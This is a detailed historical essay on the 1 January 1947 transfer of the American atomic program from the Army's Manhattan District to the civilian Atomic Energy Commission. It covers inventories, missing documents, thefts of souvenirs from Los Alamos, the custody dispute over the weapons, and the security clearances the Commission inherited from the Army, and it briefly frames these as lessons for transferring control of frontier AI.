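# The 1947 transfer of the American atomic program to civilian control: its security record and what it suggests for frontier AI

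## The transfer of 1 January 1947 and who took part in it

At midnight on 31 December 1946, the United States Army transferred the program that had built the first atomic bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission (the Commission), a new civilian agency with five members. The Manhattan Engineer District (the District), the Army organization that had run the program since 1942, handed over its plants, weapons, materials, records and civilian staff. Security was a concern before and after the transfer. Soviet agents had been inside the wartime project, and in 1949 the Commission had to explain to Congress how uranium had gone missing from one of its laboratories. The episode also bears on how safely control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, could pass between companies and governments.

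### The Army's program and the case for a civilian agency

The District was part of the Army's Corps of Engineers, and Major General Leslie R. Groves directed the whole project. At its wartime peak it employed about 130,000 people. In its history of the effort, the Department of Energy compares the project's plants and payroll with those of the American automobile industry of the time. Almost nobody outside the project knew it existed until President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

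Groves at first expected to hand the program over soon after the war. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, a short account of the postwar months, he therefore closed the marginal plants and tried to keep the rest in good order. By early 1946 he saw that the wait might be long, and he began making commitments that would bind his successors. He extended most of the operating contracts to the middle of 1947. When DuPont insisted on leaving the plutonium works at Hanford, he brought in General Electric and promised it a new government-owned laboratory as part of the deal.

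The program still deteriorated. So many experienced people left the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos that the Army concluded it could not, for the time being, keep the plutonium bomb ready for use. At Hanford, the graphite cores of the three reactors were swelling, and in March 1946 the Army put one reactor on standby and cut the power of the other two. Any fair judgment of the Commission has to start from the fact that the program was already losing people and capacity under the people who built it.

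The Army did not expect to keep the program permanently, but Congress fought over how large a role the military would have in its successor. In July 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy, drafted a bill for a nine-member commission with a strong military presence. It went to Congress in October as the May-Johnson bill. Truman backed it, and Groves was among those who testified for it. Many of the project's own scientists, especially in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, opposed it. They had tolerated military control of research during the war and wanted to exchange scientific information freely again in peacetime. They also objected to the penalties for security violations, which ran to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

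The bill lost support, Truman dropped it, and in December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a reference entry begun by the historian Alex Wellerstein, Congress and eventually Truman thought the first bill gave the military too much power over the future of nuclear technology. Groves opposed McMahon's bill. He thought its security provisions were weak and its military presence too small. He wanted part-time commissioners because he thought more eminent people would accept the job, and he did not want civilians to hold the bombs.

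He lost on the last two points. Congress partly accepted the first two, giving the armed services a formal channel and making punishments much harsher. Scientists had objected to ten years in prison, but under the final law a spy could face execution. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946, the House passed it on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

### What the 1946 Act set up

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Commission five full-time members, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent, and a General Manager who ran it day to day. The Act also made the Commission the owner, on behalf of the United States, of all fissionable material, whoever had produced it, and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Fissionable material was the Act's term for substances, such as uranium-235 and plutonium, that can release atomic energy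 in a chain reaction.

Congress also placed legal controls on what it called "restricted data", meaning information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if a jury recommended it. Access now depended on an FBI investigation and a decision by the Commission, with a temporary exception for people the Army had already trusted.

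The weapons also passed to the civilian Commission, which kept custody of them unless the President directed it to deliver bombs to the armed forces. Custody means physical possession of an asset and the duty to guard and account for it. *The President and the Bomb* points out that this arrangement settled who held the weapons but left open who could order their use.

Two bodies watched over the Commission from outside. The Military Liaison Committee consisted of officers from the War and Navy Departments, at first six of them under Lieutenant General Lewis H. Brereton. The Commission had to consult the committee on every matter that the committee judged to have a military application. If the committee objected to something the Commission did, it could take the matter to the Secretary of War or of the Navy, who could take it to the President. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (the Joint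 Committee) had nine senators and nine representatives, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed." The General Advisory Committee gave the Commission scientific and technical advice. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, and all nine of its members had worked on the wartime program.

When something went wrong after January 1947, many people might have contributed to it. The Commission was legally responsible, but contractors did most of the work, the FBI investigated the Commission's staff, and military officers and legislators had a right to know what it was doing.

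### From signature to transfer

For almost three months after Truman signed the Act there were no commissioners, and the Army kept running the program. Truman named the five on 28 October 1946, while the Senate was in recess. They needed time to leave their other jobs because the law forbade outside employment. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Initial Report of the Commission* (1947) describes what followed. On 12 November the members left Washington for Oak Ridge with Colonel Kenneth D. Nichols, who ran the District under Groves. They held their first formal meeting on 13 November, toured the main sites for the next two weeks, and spent much of December on the details of property, money, staff and contracts. The Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, had promised to keep the program running in the meantime, but had urged them to take over as early as possible and release his soldiers.

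The Act told the President to direct the transfer but did not itself move anything, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Presidential Executive Order 9816* notes. Truman directed it on 31 December in *Executive Order 9816* (Office of the Federal Register, 1946), effective at midnight that night. The order covered all fissionable material, all atomic weapons and their parts, the plants, the technical information, the contracts, and everything else the District held, except items the Army might ask to keep. The District's civilian employees became employees of the Commission, while its soldiers and sailors stayed in the military and worked for the Commission on loan.

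The new commissioners had seven weeks between their first meeting and the transfer to take over an enterprise spread across thirteen states, and they dealt with the shortage of time mainly by changing as little as possible. They made Nichols Acting Deputy General Manager, told everyone to go on doing the same work in the same way, and kept the Army's security measures in force. *Lilienthal and Groves comments on CEW transfer to AEC*, from the history pages of the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, reprints the messages that employees there read in their local paper on 2 January. Lilienthal, the new chairman, promised them the same grades, pay and assignments. Groves thanked them and wrote that his active part would end at midnight on 31 December.

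The Senate had still not voted on any of the five commissioners. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes them in these months as fully responsible for the program by law and executive order, but with an uncertain mandate to lead it. Hearings opened on 27 January. On 3 April, after a bitter debate, senators voted 52 to 38 against sending the nominations back to committee. They held the formal vote on the nominations on 9 April, fourteen weeks after the transfer.

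### The people

David E. Lilienthal, the chairman, was a lawyer who had led the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and sold electric power across the upper South. He told senators that he had no scientific background worth mentioning. Robert F. Bacher, a nuclear physicist from Cornell University who had directed a division at Los Alamos, was the only scientist among the five commissioners. He was reluctant to take the post but believed that no scientist would be appointed if he declined. Lewis L. Strauss was a financier who had spent the war in the Navy Department. Sumner T. Pike was a businessman and a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and William W. Waymack was a newspaper editor from Iowa.

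Truman named Carroll L. Wilson General Manager only two days before the transfer. Wilson was thirty-six and had been an assistant to the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then to Vannevar Bush, who organized American science for the war. When a senator asked whether he had ever met a payroll, Wilson could cite only eight months at a research company with 150 employees. He now ran an organization several hundred times that size.

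Groves agreed to consult for the Commission, and by early February the Army had put him on the Military Liaison Committee. Lilienthal had warned Patterson that giving the project's former head a kind of supervisory role would probably cause trouble.

Senator Bourke B. Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican who had helped draft the 1946 Act, became chairman of the Joint Committee when his party took control of Congress in January 1947. He defended Lilienthal on the Senate floor that spring, but two years later he was Lilienthal's chief accuser.

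### The sites and the companies that ran them

By the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's own count, the District had more than 5,000 direct employees, military and civilian, in December 1946, and its contractors had more than 50,000 people working in its installations. Hewlett and Duncan count 38,000 contractor employees at the time of the transfer, and about 6,000 soldiers and government civilians. Part of the difference between the contractor figures may come from job cuts at one of the Oak Ridge plants, which Groves had proposed in December and the Commission had accepted. On either count, contractor employees outnumbered the government's by at least six to one.

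Four sites matter most for what follows.

| Site | Main work | Operator in January 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | District headquarters; separating uranium-235; research | Tennessee Eastman, Carbide & Carbon Chemicals, Monsanto |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | General Electric |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Weapons research | University of California |
| Argonne, Chicago | Nuclear research | University of Chicago |

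Oak Ridge was by far the largest. Half of the program's civilian and contractor workforce worked there, and it included a government-owned town of 40,000 people. Argonne's name was new, but the laboratory had grown out of the wartime Metallurgical Laboratory in 1946 and still occupied part of the university's campus.

The United States owned the plants, the bombs and the material in them both before and after the transfer. The transfer changed which part of the government was responsible for them and the law it worked under. The Manhattan District had operated largely on the President's wartime powers, while the Atomic Energy Commission had a statute, its own budget and a committee of Congress to report to.

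The transfer also left the same contractors running the plants and laboratories. Groves had relied on private companies and universities because he wanted speed, and he kept only small groups of officers and officials at each site to administer the contract, maintain security and oversee the work. The 1946 Act allowed the Commission to replace the contractors with its own employees, but the Commission decided before January to keep them. Hewlett and Duncan give two reasons: the members had enough problems without rebuilding the whole structure, and Lilienthal and his colleagues thought that contractors and strong local offices were good public administration anyway. The Act did require production contractors to report to the Commission, submit to frequent inspection and obey its security rules, but most of the staff, from chemists to stock clerks, worked for the same company or university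 in January as in December.

### When a breach happened, when it came to light, and who took the blame

That continuity makes it easy to blame a failure on the wrong regime. In a hypothetical case, a chemist at Hanford takes home a notebook of plutonium data in May 1945. In June 1947 a clerk notices that it is missing, and a senator accuses the Commission of losing atomic secrets. Anyone who sorted such cases by the date of the headlines would count this one against civilian control, although the chemist took the notebook while the Army ran the program, more than a year and a half before the Commission took charge.

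The date of the breach does not fully settle who was at fault either. In this example, the Commission had held the files for five months before anyone noticed anything missing, and it might fairly have to explain the delay. The Army would have to explain why nobody had noticed in the nineteen months before that. Discovering a loss can even count in an agency's favor, since an office that checks its papers will find more of them missing than one that never does. A run of losses reported after January 1947 could therefore mean that the civilians were careless, or that the Army had been careless and the Commission had started checking.

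The date of the breach can be the hardest of the three facts to establish. The clerk in the example knows only that the notebook is missing in June 1947. To determine which regime lost it, an investigator needs a reliable count from around the day of the transfer to compare with the later one.

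## What the Commission received and what it could count

The Army gave the Commission inventories of the bombs and the material inside them, dating from around the day of the transfer, but no complete inventory of anything else. Without one for the secret papers, people who argued about missing documents in 1947 could not establish when the documents had disappeared.

The transfer gave the Commission custody of the program, while the United States kept ownership. The Commission took custody of all the District's papers at once, before it knew everything they contained.

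### What the order transferred and what the armed services kept

One clause of Executive Order 9816 transferred to the Commission all property of certain kinds, such as bombs, plants and technical data, that any government agency owned. Another transferred everything, including records, that the District owned or had in its "possession, custody or control." An item could therefore pass to the Commission even if the Army had not listed it or did not know it had it.

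To keep an item, the Secretary of War had to name it specifically in writing. If the Commission agreed after examining the facts, the Army kept the item. If not, the President decided. Anything the Secretary did not name went to the Commission. The order listed no exceptions and set no deadline for these requests. It also required agencies to give the Commission an "accounting and inventory" of the property, but set no date for it. The two sides were to agree on how detailed the inventory should be, and the Director of the Bureau of the Budget would decide if they could not.

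By June 1947, at least some of the files that the District had kept on its own people had passed from the Army to the Commission. That month, according to Hewlett and Duncan, Lilienthal told his staff to find out how a visiting congressman had seen files at Oak Ridge on employees whom the Commission was struggling to clear. The District called these intelligence files. Under its security manual of November 1945, District headquarters kept the files on officers, and local offices kept those on contractors' workers, even after a worker had left. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) reprints these rules.

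The armed services kept their soldiers and soon had their own atomic weapons organization. On 29 January 1947 Patterson and the Secretary of the Navy, James Forrestal, created the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which trained military teams to assemble bombs and handled storage and physical security. Groves, who had given up the bombs in December, became its chief in February. Its main base was Sandia, on the edge of Albuquerque, where a branch of the Los Alamos laboratory engineered and assembled the weapons. By that summer the general commanding Sandia reported to Groves, who was therefore again in charge of the soldiers guarding the bombs.

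### The inventory the Army could not supply

Late in 1946 the Commission asked the District for complete inventories of all its property, including classified material. The Army objected that it had no comprehensive inventory and could not finish one before the handover. The Commission reluctantly settled for inventories of weapons and fissionable material. It also assumed that the District's security procedures worked, and kept them in force for the time being. Its staff discovered only later that partial lists of secret documents existed and that, according to those lists, some documents were missing.

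This account comes from Hewlett and Duncan's summary of a statement that Lilienthal read to the Joint Committee on 22 July 1947. He was under attack over missing papers and had a strong motive to attribute their loss to the Army. But the partial lists fit what he said. If the District had kept a full register of its secret documents, the Commission's staff would presumably have found it.

Taking the shorter inventory was defensible. The commissioners had little time, and counting all the papers would have caused a long delay. Weapons and fissionable material were also the most dangerous things in the program, and there were few enough of them to count. The assumption about security procedures is harder to defend. The Army had just admitted that it could not list its secrets, which was a reason to check how well it had guarded them.

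The District had kept better track of its employees than of its documents. Its manual required a data card at headquarters for every employee, submitted as soon as the person started work. According to Lilienthal, the District had nothing comparable for documents.

### Bacher's inspection of the stockpile

Bacher, the only commissioner who had helped to build a bomb, went to Los Alamos around the time of the transfer to inspect the stockpile. A snowstorm delayed his flight back, making him late for the first meeting of the General Advisory Committee on 3 January. He gave the committee the figures for weapons and production at its meeting on 2 February, just after another trip to Los Alamos. Lilienthal allowed him to give the figures only aloud, with military officers present, and only to within 20 percent of their true values. The staff left the room and the members closed their notebooks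 before Bacher recited the numbers, which only Groves and a very few of his people had known a few weeks earlier.

Even in 1972, classification rules kept many such figures out of Hewlett and Duncan's history. The history does describe the report that the commissioners took to Truman on 3 April 1947. Bacher's visits presumably supplied part of that report. It called the supply of bombs "very small" and left a blank for the number, which Lilienthal filled in aloud. None of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up, and the soldiers who were to replace them had not finished their training. Some critical components were dangerously scarce.

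Truman was visibly shocked. Two weeks later he approved a related memorandum on production, which also had blanks for the numbers. He asked Lilienthal to fill them in and keep the paper in the Commission's files, because it was too sensitive even for the White House files. This secrecy protected the figures, but it also left very few people able to notice a mistake in them.

Figures made public later show that the number of bombs depended on which parts were counted. In August 1946 Sandia held mechanical and electrical assemblies for about 50 Nagasaki-type bombs, but only nine of the cores that went inside them were in storage, so the country could have put together at most nine such bombs. In 1947 the number of cores had risen to just 13.

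It might have managed fewer, because each bomb also needed an initiator, a small device that released neutrons to start the chain reaction. The initiators depended on polonium, which loses half its radioactivity in about 140 days, so technicians had to take them out, test them and replace the weak ones. A correct count of usable bombs could therefore go out of date within months even if nobody touched the stockpile.

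Truman evidently had fewer usable bombs than he had supposed, but this was not a security loss, and the commissioners did not report any missing. Nichols gave two reasons for the small number in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Kenneth Nichols*, recorded in 1986: the war was over, so there was no urgency, and the program was trying to move weapons manufacture from Los Alamos to industry.

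### What "missing" could mean for a document

The papers were in a much worse state. The Commission had taken custody of millions of documents with only partial lists of them. People had often destroyed documents without recording it, so thousands that had probably been burned still counted as unaccounted for. Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Chicago all had documents unaccounted for. The Commission's own staff also could not account for some of the documents they had written since January.

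Suppose a laboratory lists 10,000 reports and a clerk can find only 9,900. If the laboratory burned 90 of the missing reports and kept certificates of their destruction, the clerk has ten left to explain. Without the certificates, the clerk has to explain all 100 and can't tell which were burned, borrowed by a physicist or taken by a spy.

An incomplete list can also hide a theft, because if a soldier steals a report that nobody listed, the clerk's count will still match the list. The number of missing documents could therefore have been higher or lower than the number of thefts, and in 1947 nobody could tell which.

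Lilienthal told the Joint Committee that there was no evidence that anyone had illegally removed documents, except in one case the FBI had already investigated. With records in this condition, the lack of evidence was weak reassurance. Within seven months, the government had charged four more men with taking or copying secret material at Los Alamos.

### The von der Luft and Wallis case

The case Lilienthal had in mind involved two Army sergeants, Alexander von der Luft and Ernest D. Wallis. They left Los Alamos in March 1946, while the Army was in charge, and took highly classified weapon information with them as souvenirs. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, von der Luft had documents and Wallis had negatives of official photographs.

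Thirteen months later, on 30 April 1947, the FBI told Thomas O. Jones, the Commission's acting director of security, that it had received a tip about documents missing from Los Alamos. A check of the files confirmed the loss and led to the two men. Von der Luft, by then a student at Princeton, helped the FBI recover the papers.

The breach happened under the Army and came to light under the Commission, which had held the files for the last four of those thirteen months. Neither organization discovered it by checking its own papers, and apparently nobody had been using the records to look for losses. But the records were good enough that, once the FBI had passed on the tip, staff could use them to confirm the loss and identify the men.

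The news also traveled slowly inside the Commission. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Lilienthal learned of the case on the evening of 5 June, five weeks after the FBI spoke to Jones. He reported it to the Joint Committee on 17 June and stressed that the theft had happened at an Army installation before the Commission existed. That was true, but the case still contributed to a press and political uproar in July.

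Prosecution was also difficult. The men had taken the material months before Congress passed the 1946 Act, so the government could not charge them under it. It had to rely on older laws against removing government records and find a way to try the case without revealing weapon information in court. In mid-July neither man was under arrest, and von der Luft had gone to Canada. He pleaded guilty in August.

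### Other souvenirs from Los Alamos

The 1951 study by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy has a section on serious breaches unrelated to espionage. It covers six soldiers at Los Alamos who took or copied secret papers and photographs, and a seventh man who took plutonium. Prosecutors did not allege that any of the seven belonged to a spy network.

| Man | What he took, and when | When it came to light | Outcome |
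|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Luft | Documents, by March 1946 | April 1947 | Four years' probation |
| Wallis | Photographic negatives, March 1946 | April 1947 | Suspended sentence of a year and a day |
| Kivi | Photographs, during Army service | By October 1947 | 18 months in prison |
| Thompson | Negatives and photographs | By January 1948, through the Wallis and Kivi investigation | $250 in fines |
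| Paporello | Photographs, while at Los Alamos | By January 1948 | Six months in prison and $500 in fines |
| Michaels | His own prints from Wallis's negatives, by June 1946 | By February 1948 | Prosecutor dropped the charges |
| Simons | Plutonium, by July 1946 | August 1950 | 18 months in prison |

The sentences for similar conduct varied widely. Kivi went to prison for a year and a half over photographs, while von der Luft, who had taken documents, stayed free.

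Michaels was charged over prints he made for himself from negatives that Wallis had. Even a perfect inventory of a laboratory's negatives would not have revealed this kind of loss, because making a print leaves the negative where it was.

Sanford Simons worked at Los Alamos as a soldier from August 1944 and then as a civilian scientist until July 1946. On 22 August 1950 the FBI arrested him for illegally possessing fissionable material. He had taken a glass vial containing plutonium and buried it under his house. He said that he had always liked collecting mineral samples, that the plutonium was a souvenir, and that he had hidden it because he was afraid one of his children might touch it. He said he had also taken uranium, and that the FBI had removed it from his home two years earlier. If so, the FBI had already been to his house and left without the plutonium.

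The Commission received inventories of two things, one of which was fissionable material, but that inventory would not have exposed Simons. His vial had left Los Alamos at least five months before the transfer, so even an accurate count in December 1946 would not have included it. A count at handover gives the new custodian a baseline for detecting later losses. To find earlier ones, somebody would have had to compare it with the Army's records of what the plants had produced and the laboratories had used. The Commission would have to deal with that kind of accounting again in 1949, over uranium missing from Argonne.

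The Joint Committee's study also includes a British case. On 8 August 1950 Frank Greenlees, an official of the British atomic program, was traveling by train from London to Blackpool with a suitcase of secret papers. He left his compartment for three minutes and came back to find the suitcase gone. The police traced it within three days, with every document still inside, and arrested an ordinary thief who had not known what he was stealing. The theft was quick to discover and the damage easy to judge because Greenlees knew what he had been carrying. A comparable theft at Los Alamos was discovered only after thirteen months, through a tip.

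### The dispute over who should hold finished weapons

The Commission had decided in December 1946 to take custody of all atomic weapons, but at Sandia the following summer it was hard to say who had them. According to Hewlett and Duncan, an Army officer, Colonel Gilbert M. Dorland, was personally responsible for the weapon materials there. He took orders about the materials from Wilson, the Commission's General Manager, and about everything else from General Robert M. Montague, the commander at Sandia, who reported to Groves.

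The problem became pressing in July 1947, when Carroll L. Tyler, a retired Navy captain, arrived to manage the Commission's work at Los Alamos and Sandia. Brigadier General James McCormack, who ran the Commission's weapons division, proposed that Tyler be responsible for the stockpile, inspect it regularly and control access to it, while Montague would provide the storage buildings and guard them.

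The Military Liaison Committee discussed the proposal with Wilson on 13 August. Brereton wanted a much more detailed division of duties. Groves suggested simply asking the President to give all weapons and weapon parts to the armed forces, as the 1946 Act allowed. Wilson answered that Truman had already settled the question in the executive order. Groves also pointed out that Tyler could not really be responsible for the stockpile unless he commanded the troops guarding it.

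The objection was fair, because custody involves both guarding and accounting, and McCormack's plan gave them to different organizations. If a core had disappeared from Sandia, each could have blamed the other. McCormack's deputy, Captain James S. Russell of the Navy, worked out a joint directive with Groves the next day, and Tyler and Montague accepted it within a week with minor differences. The directive worked well enough in practice, but to get it the Commission gave up its claim to sole and complete authority over the weapons.

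The services were not satisfied. Their main concern was that, if war came, they would lose time collecting the bombs from a civilian agency. A board that had evaluated the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini had already asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to consider whether the armed forces should control all fissionable material once the plants had produced it. In September Brereton sought the service secretaries' support. The Navy backed him, but General Dwight D. Eisenhower, the Army's Chief of Staff, preferred an agreement that would recognize both the Commission's present responsibility and the need to transfer the weapons eventually. On 12 November Brereton wrote to the Commission that the armed forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready at all times.

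There were hardly any completed weapons to hand over. The bombs were stored as parts, and assembling one took a trained team. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project formed its first assembly team in August 1947, the month Groves proposed taking everything, and its second in December. For most of that year, a transfer would have given the services bombs they could barely have assembled without civilian help. The services' argument for a transfer became stronger as they trained more teams.

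In July 1948 Truman rejected the armed services' request for custody of the bombs and left custody with the Commission. He could still order bombs delivered to the services under the 1946 Act. Hewlett and Duncan date the first break in civilian custody to the Korean War.

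## Clearances carried over from the Army

When the Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947, thousands of people had access to atomic secrets because an Army officer had decided to trust them. The 1946 Act let them keep that access until the FBI had investigated them, and the program could hardly have kept running otherwise. As a result, the Commission spent its first months relying on people it had not examined, and then had to judge the doubtful ones under a different rule from the Army's.

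### What a clearance decides

A clearance is an official decision that a person may have access to restricted data. It is a judgment about risk, and it is easy to confuse with judgments about loyalty, suitability and need to know. Loyalty concerns which country a person would side with. Suitability is general fitness for the job, including honesty, sobriety and skill. Need to know means that a cleared person should see a particular secret only if the job requires it.

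Loyalty, clearance and need to know were separate matters. A loyal machinist whose parents lived under a hostile government might be open to blackmail, so an official could refuse him a clearance without doubting his loyalty. A chemist at Hanford might have a clearance but no need to know how many bombs were stored at Sandia.

According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the District's need-to-know regulations allowed employees only the minimum of secret information that their jobs required. They also directed managers to divide staff into small teams that did not discuss or inspect each other's work. Groves called this compartmentalization "the very heart of security." It limited what a wrongly cleared employee could give away.

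### How the Army decided whom to trust

During the war the government had no uniform requirements for security investigations, and the FBI did not routinely carry them out. Hewlett and Duncan write that commanders like Groves used their own judgment to set the criteria. The District ran a routine check on its recruits and investigated further if the check turned up something worrying or too little information, which was often the case for scientists who had recently come from abroad. It relied on the British government's assurances about the British scientists who joined the project, including the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs.

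Trained scientists were scarce, so the project's leaders weighed the risk of employing someone against what that person could contribute to the bomb. Groves later said that every security decision, including those on clearances, had to serve the overriding aim of finishing the weapon quickly. A physicist could therefore be cleared despite a background that might keep out a stock clerk.

The District also kept watching people after it let them in. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, undercover agents worked in the project's offices, laboratories and plants, and members of surveillance squads posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers. When investigators identified employees at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley who were passing information to the Soviet Union, the laboratory dismissed them. The Army then drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings where it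 could observe them.

A wartime clearance was only one of several protections. An officer who doubted a scientist could clear him and have him followed. The Army could also draft a suspect and send him to the Pacific. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the Army's clearances, but as a civilian employer in peacetime it did not have that power.

### The three provisions of the 1946 Act

Congress replaced the commander's discretion with a procedure. The first provision of the law, as passed, covered contractors. A company or university working for the Commission had to agree in writing to deny a person access to restricted data until the FBI had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty." The Commission then had to determine that granting access would "not endanger the common defense or security."

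The FBI thus gathered the facts and the Commission made the decision. The Commission had trouble convincing J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, that it meant to keep these roles separate. It also refused to give his agents free access to its installations and files.

The second provision barred the Commission from employing anyone on its own staff until the FBI had investigated and reported on them, except "in case of emergency," which the Act did not define. The provision on contractors, who employed most of the people in the program, had no such exception. In 1949 Hickenlooper attacked the Commission for giving 3,280 people early access.

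The third provision, the carry-over clause, let anyone the District had given access to restricted data keep that access for as long as the new investigations took, with no deadline. It also let the Commission employ anyone who had worked for the District.

The Act did not, however, require the Commission to keep anyone the Army had cleared. It said that such people "may be permitted access," so the Commission could exclude a person it distrusted without waiting for the FBI. After 1 January, the Commission therefore shared responsibility with the Army for every inherited clearance it left in force.

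The Act also required the Commission to provide for "administrative review" of any decision to dismiss an employee. This protected the Commission's own staff but did not clearly cover a contractor's chemist who lost his clearance and, with it, his job.

### What the carry-over clause risked and what it saved

If the Army had misjudged someone, the clause left that person inside the program. The Commission knew this was a real possibility. In November 1946 Groves told Lilienthal that wartime pressures had forced him to hire some people with questionable backgrounds and associations, and he suggested that the new law gave the Commission a good reason to get rid of them.

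Lilienthal had reasons to hesitate. These people had worked hard for the project during the war, and dismissing them in peacetime would have caused a political row. Some of their cases were still open because they were difficult, and the Commission did not yet have criteria for deciding them. Groves's advice was also convenient for Groves, who had hired these people when he needed them and was now leaving his successors to dismiss them.

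Doing without the carry-over clause would have been far more disruptive. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948) reports that the FBI completed more than 40,000 full background investigations in 1947. Counts of the program's workforce at the transfer range from 44,000 to 55,000. At the FBI's 1947 pace, investigating all of them would have taken roughly thirteen to seventeen months, even if the Commission had hired nobody new. The actual delay would have been shorter because many workers never handled restricted data, but even a much shorter stoppage would have been serious.

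If the United States had stopped work until it had checked everyone, it could have ended up with no usable bombs, because the polonium in their initiators decayed quickly. After thirteen months without fresh supplies, only about a seventh of it would have remained.

The Commission could let most people keep working while it investigated the doubtful ones first. It eventually did this, but it started slowly. Colonel Charles H. Banks, one of Groves's intelligence officers, drafted a plan that would begin on 13 January, cover only new employees and leave those inherited from the Army for later. On 7 January security officers from the main sites concluded that even this was too ambitious and that they would have to keep using the Army's procedures for the time being.

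The Commission's first formal rules followed on 14 February. They created three kinds of clearance:

- **Q clearance** was for all Commission employees, and for contractors' employees who would handle restricted data or enter the areas where others used it. It required a full FBI investigation before the person started work.
- **P clearance** was for certain contractors' employees who would do neither. They could start immediately, and the FBI checked its existing files on them afterward.
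- **S clearance** was for frequent business visitors who would not have access to restricted data.

Jones, the security official who drafted the final version, expected a full investigation to take four weeks, but as thousands of questionnaires came in, the wait grew to six weeks or more. *Classification 116*, a National Archives guide to the FBI's files on these cases, notes that in 1947 the FBI also agreed to investigate the Joint Committee's staff and, when the Commission asked, whole companies and their senior officers. The caseload became so heavy that in 1951 the FBI began lobbying to change the law. The next year Congress moved many of the cases to the Civil Service Commission, which ran the government's ordinary hiring system.

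The delays made an old Army clearance valuable. Wilson, the General Manager, told his personnel director to wait for a full FBI investigation before hiring anyone at headquarters. If that was impractical, the director could hire former District employees without one. Anyone else needed an emergency appointment, which required a preliminary check of the FBI's files, a full written justification and Wilson's written consent. The Commission therefore used the carry-over clause to fill new jobs as well as to keep people in their existing ones.

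### The re-investigations

The great majority of FBI reports contained nothing disturbing, and the Commission quickly cleared the people concerned. The others contained derogatory information, meaning anything that counted against a person's loyalty, character or associations. Somebody then had to decide how reliable that information was and how much it mattered.

In early 1947 Jones listed the former Army employees whose files raised questions, so that the FBI could investigate them first. Boards of Commission officials handled most of the difficult cases. The hardest went to the five Commissioners, and many of these involved employees the Commission had inherited from the District.

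In June Lilienthal asked two lawyers, Archibald S. Alexander and Robert L. Finley, to examine how the Commission was handling these decisions. They studied 67 cases involving derogatory information and concluded that the staff had done "substantial justice." They found that officials had tried to rely on reasonably well-documented facts and to disregard gossip. But the lawyers wanted precise written standards, tighter procedures, a way to appeal, and a chance for applicants to answer the allegations in writing or at a hearing.

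Alexander and Finley expected the Commission to process 74,000 clearances in 1947 and to find derogatory information in about 250 of them, or roughly one in 300. That was a small share of the workforce, but reading those files closely would take a great deal of work. The forecast of 74,000 clearances was much higher than the number of full investigations the FBI completed that year. The two figures may not be comparable, since some clearances needed only a check of existing files.

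By early June, an employee at Brookhaven, a new research laboratory on Long Island, had been suspended from work for four months while the Commission decided whether to grant a clearance. A panel of outside experts recommended clearing the employee but stressed that this carried risks. On 29 July the Commissioners accepted the recommendation by four votes to one, which ended their record of unanimous decisions. Hewlett and Duncan imply that Strauss was the dissenter.

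In late July and early August, the Commissioners reviewed thirteen of the remaining inherited cases between other business. They cleared three people, denied clearance to six and put off the other four for further investigation. They recommended further hearings for three of the six they had denied.

The six refusals are weak evidence about the Army's vetting as a whole. They made up nearly half of the hard cases left after officials had settled easier ones, so that rate is a poor guide to the other tens of thousands of employees. A refusal also did not mean that the person had leaked anything. The Commission was deciding whether future access would be dangerous, so it could turn down someone who had kept every secret for four years.

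The cases also persuaded Lilienthal that the Commission needed a better system of appeal. The General Advisory Committee had suggested a review board of distinguished jurists. By the end of the year the Commission was setting up a five-member Personnel Security Review Board under Owen J. Roberts, a former Supreme Court justice. Roberts was the only judge, and the other members were the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a retired diplomat and two company presidents. The Commission asked the board to help define the grounds for refusing clearance and to provide for review of the Commission's decisions. By then the Commission had already decided nine of the thirteen cases.

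### Oppenheimer's file

The hardest inherited case was that of Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war and now chaired the Commission's scientific advisers. Over the weekend of 8 March 1947, Lilienthal received an FBI report revealing that Oppenheimer's wife had a radical background and that his brother had been a Communist. On Monday the Commissioners met in secret to discuss the report, while the Senate members of the Joint Committee were voting on whether to recommend their confirmation.

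Little of this was new to the Army. Bush and Harvard president James B. Conant, who had both helped oversee the wartime project, assured Lilienthal that Groves had known the facts when he chose Oppenheimer in 1942. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that Oppenheimer had been drawn to several Communist-front organizations in the 1930s and had given money to causes the party supported until the spring of 1942, though he had never joined the party. It also reports that he had only an interim clearance from Bush's wartime research agency when Groves formally appointed him in February 1943.

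That June Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party." Pash suggested that the Army could replace him or train a deputy who might take over, but he recommended warning Oppenheimer, keeping him in the job and assigning him two bodyguards who would also watch him. Groves visited Los Alamos and in July ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer without delay, whatever information they had about him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project."

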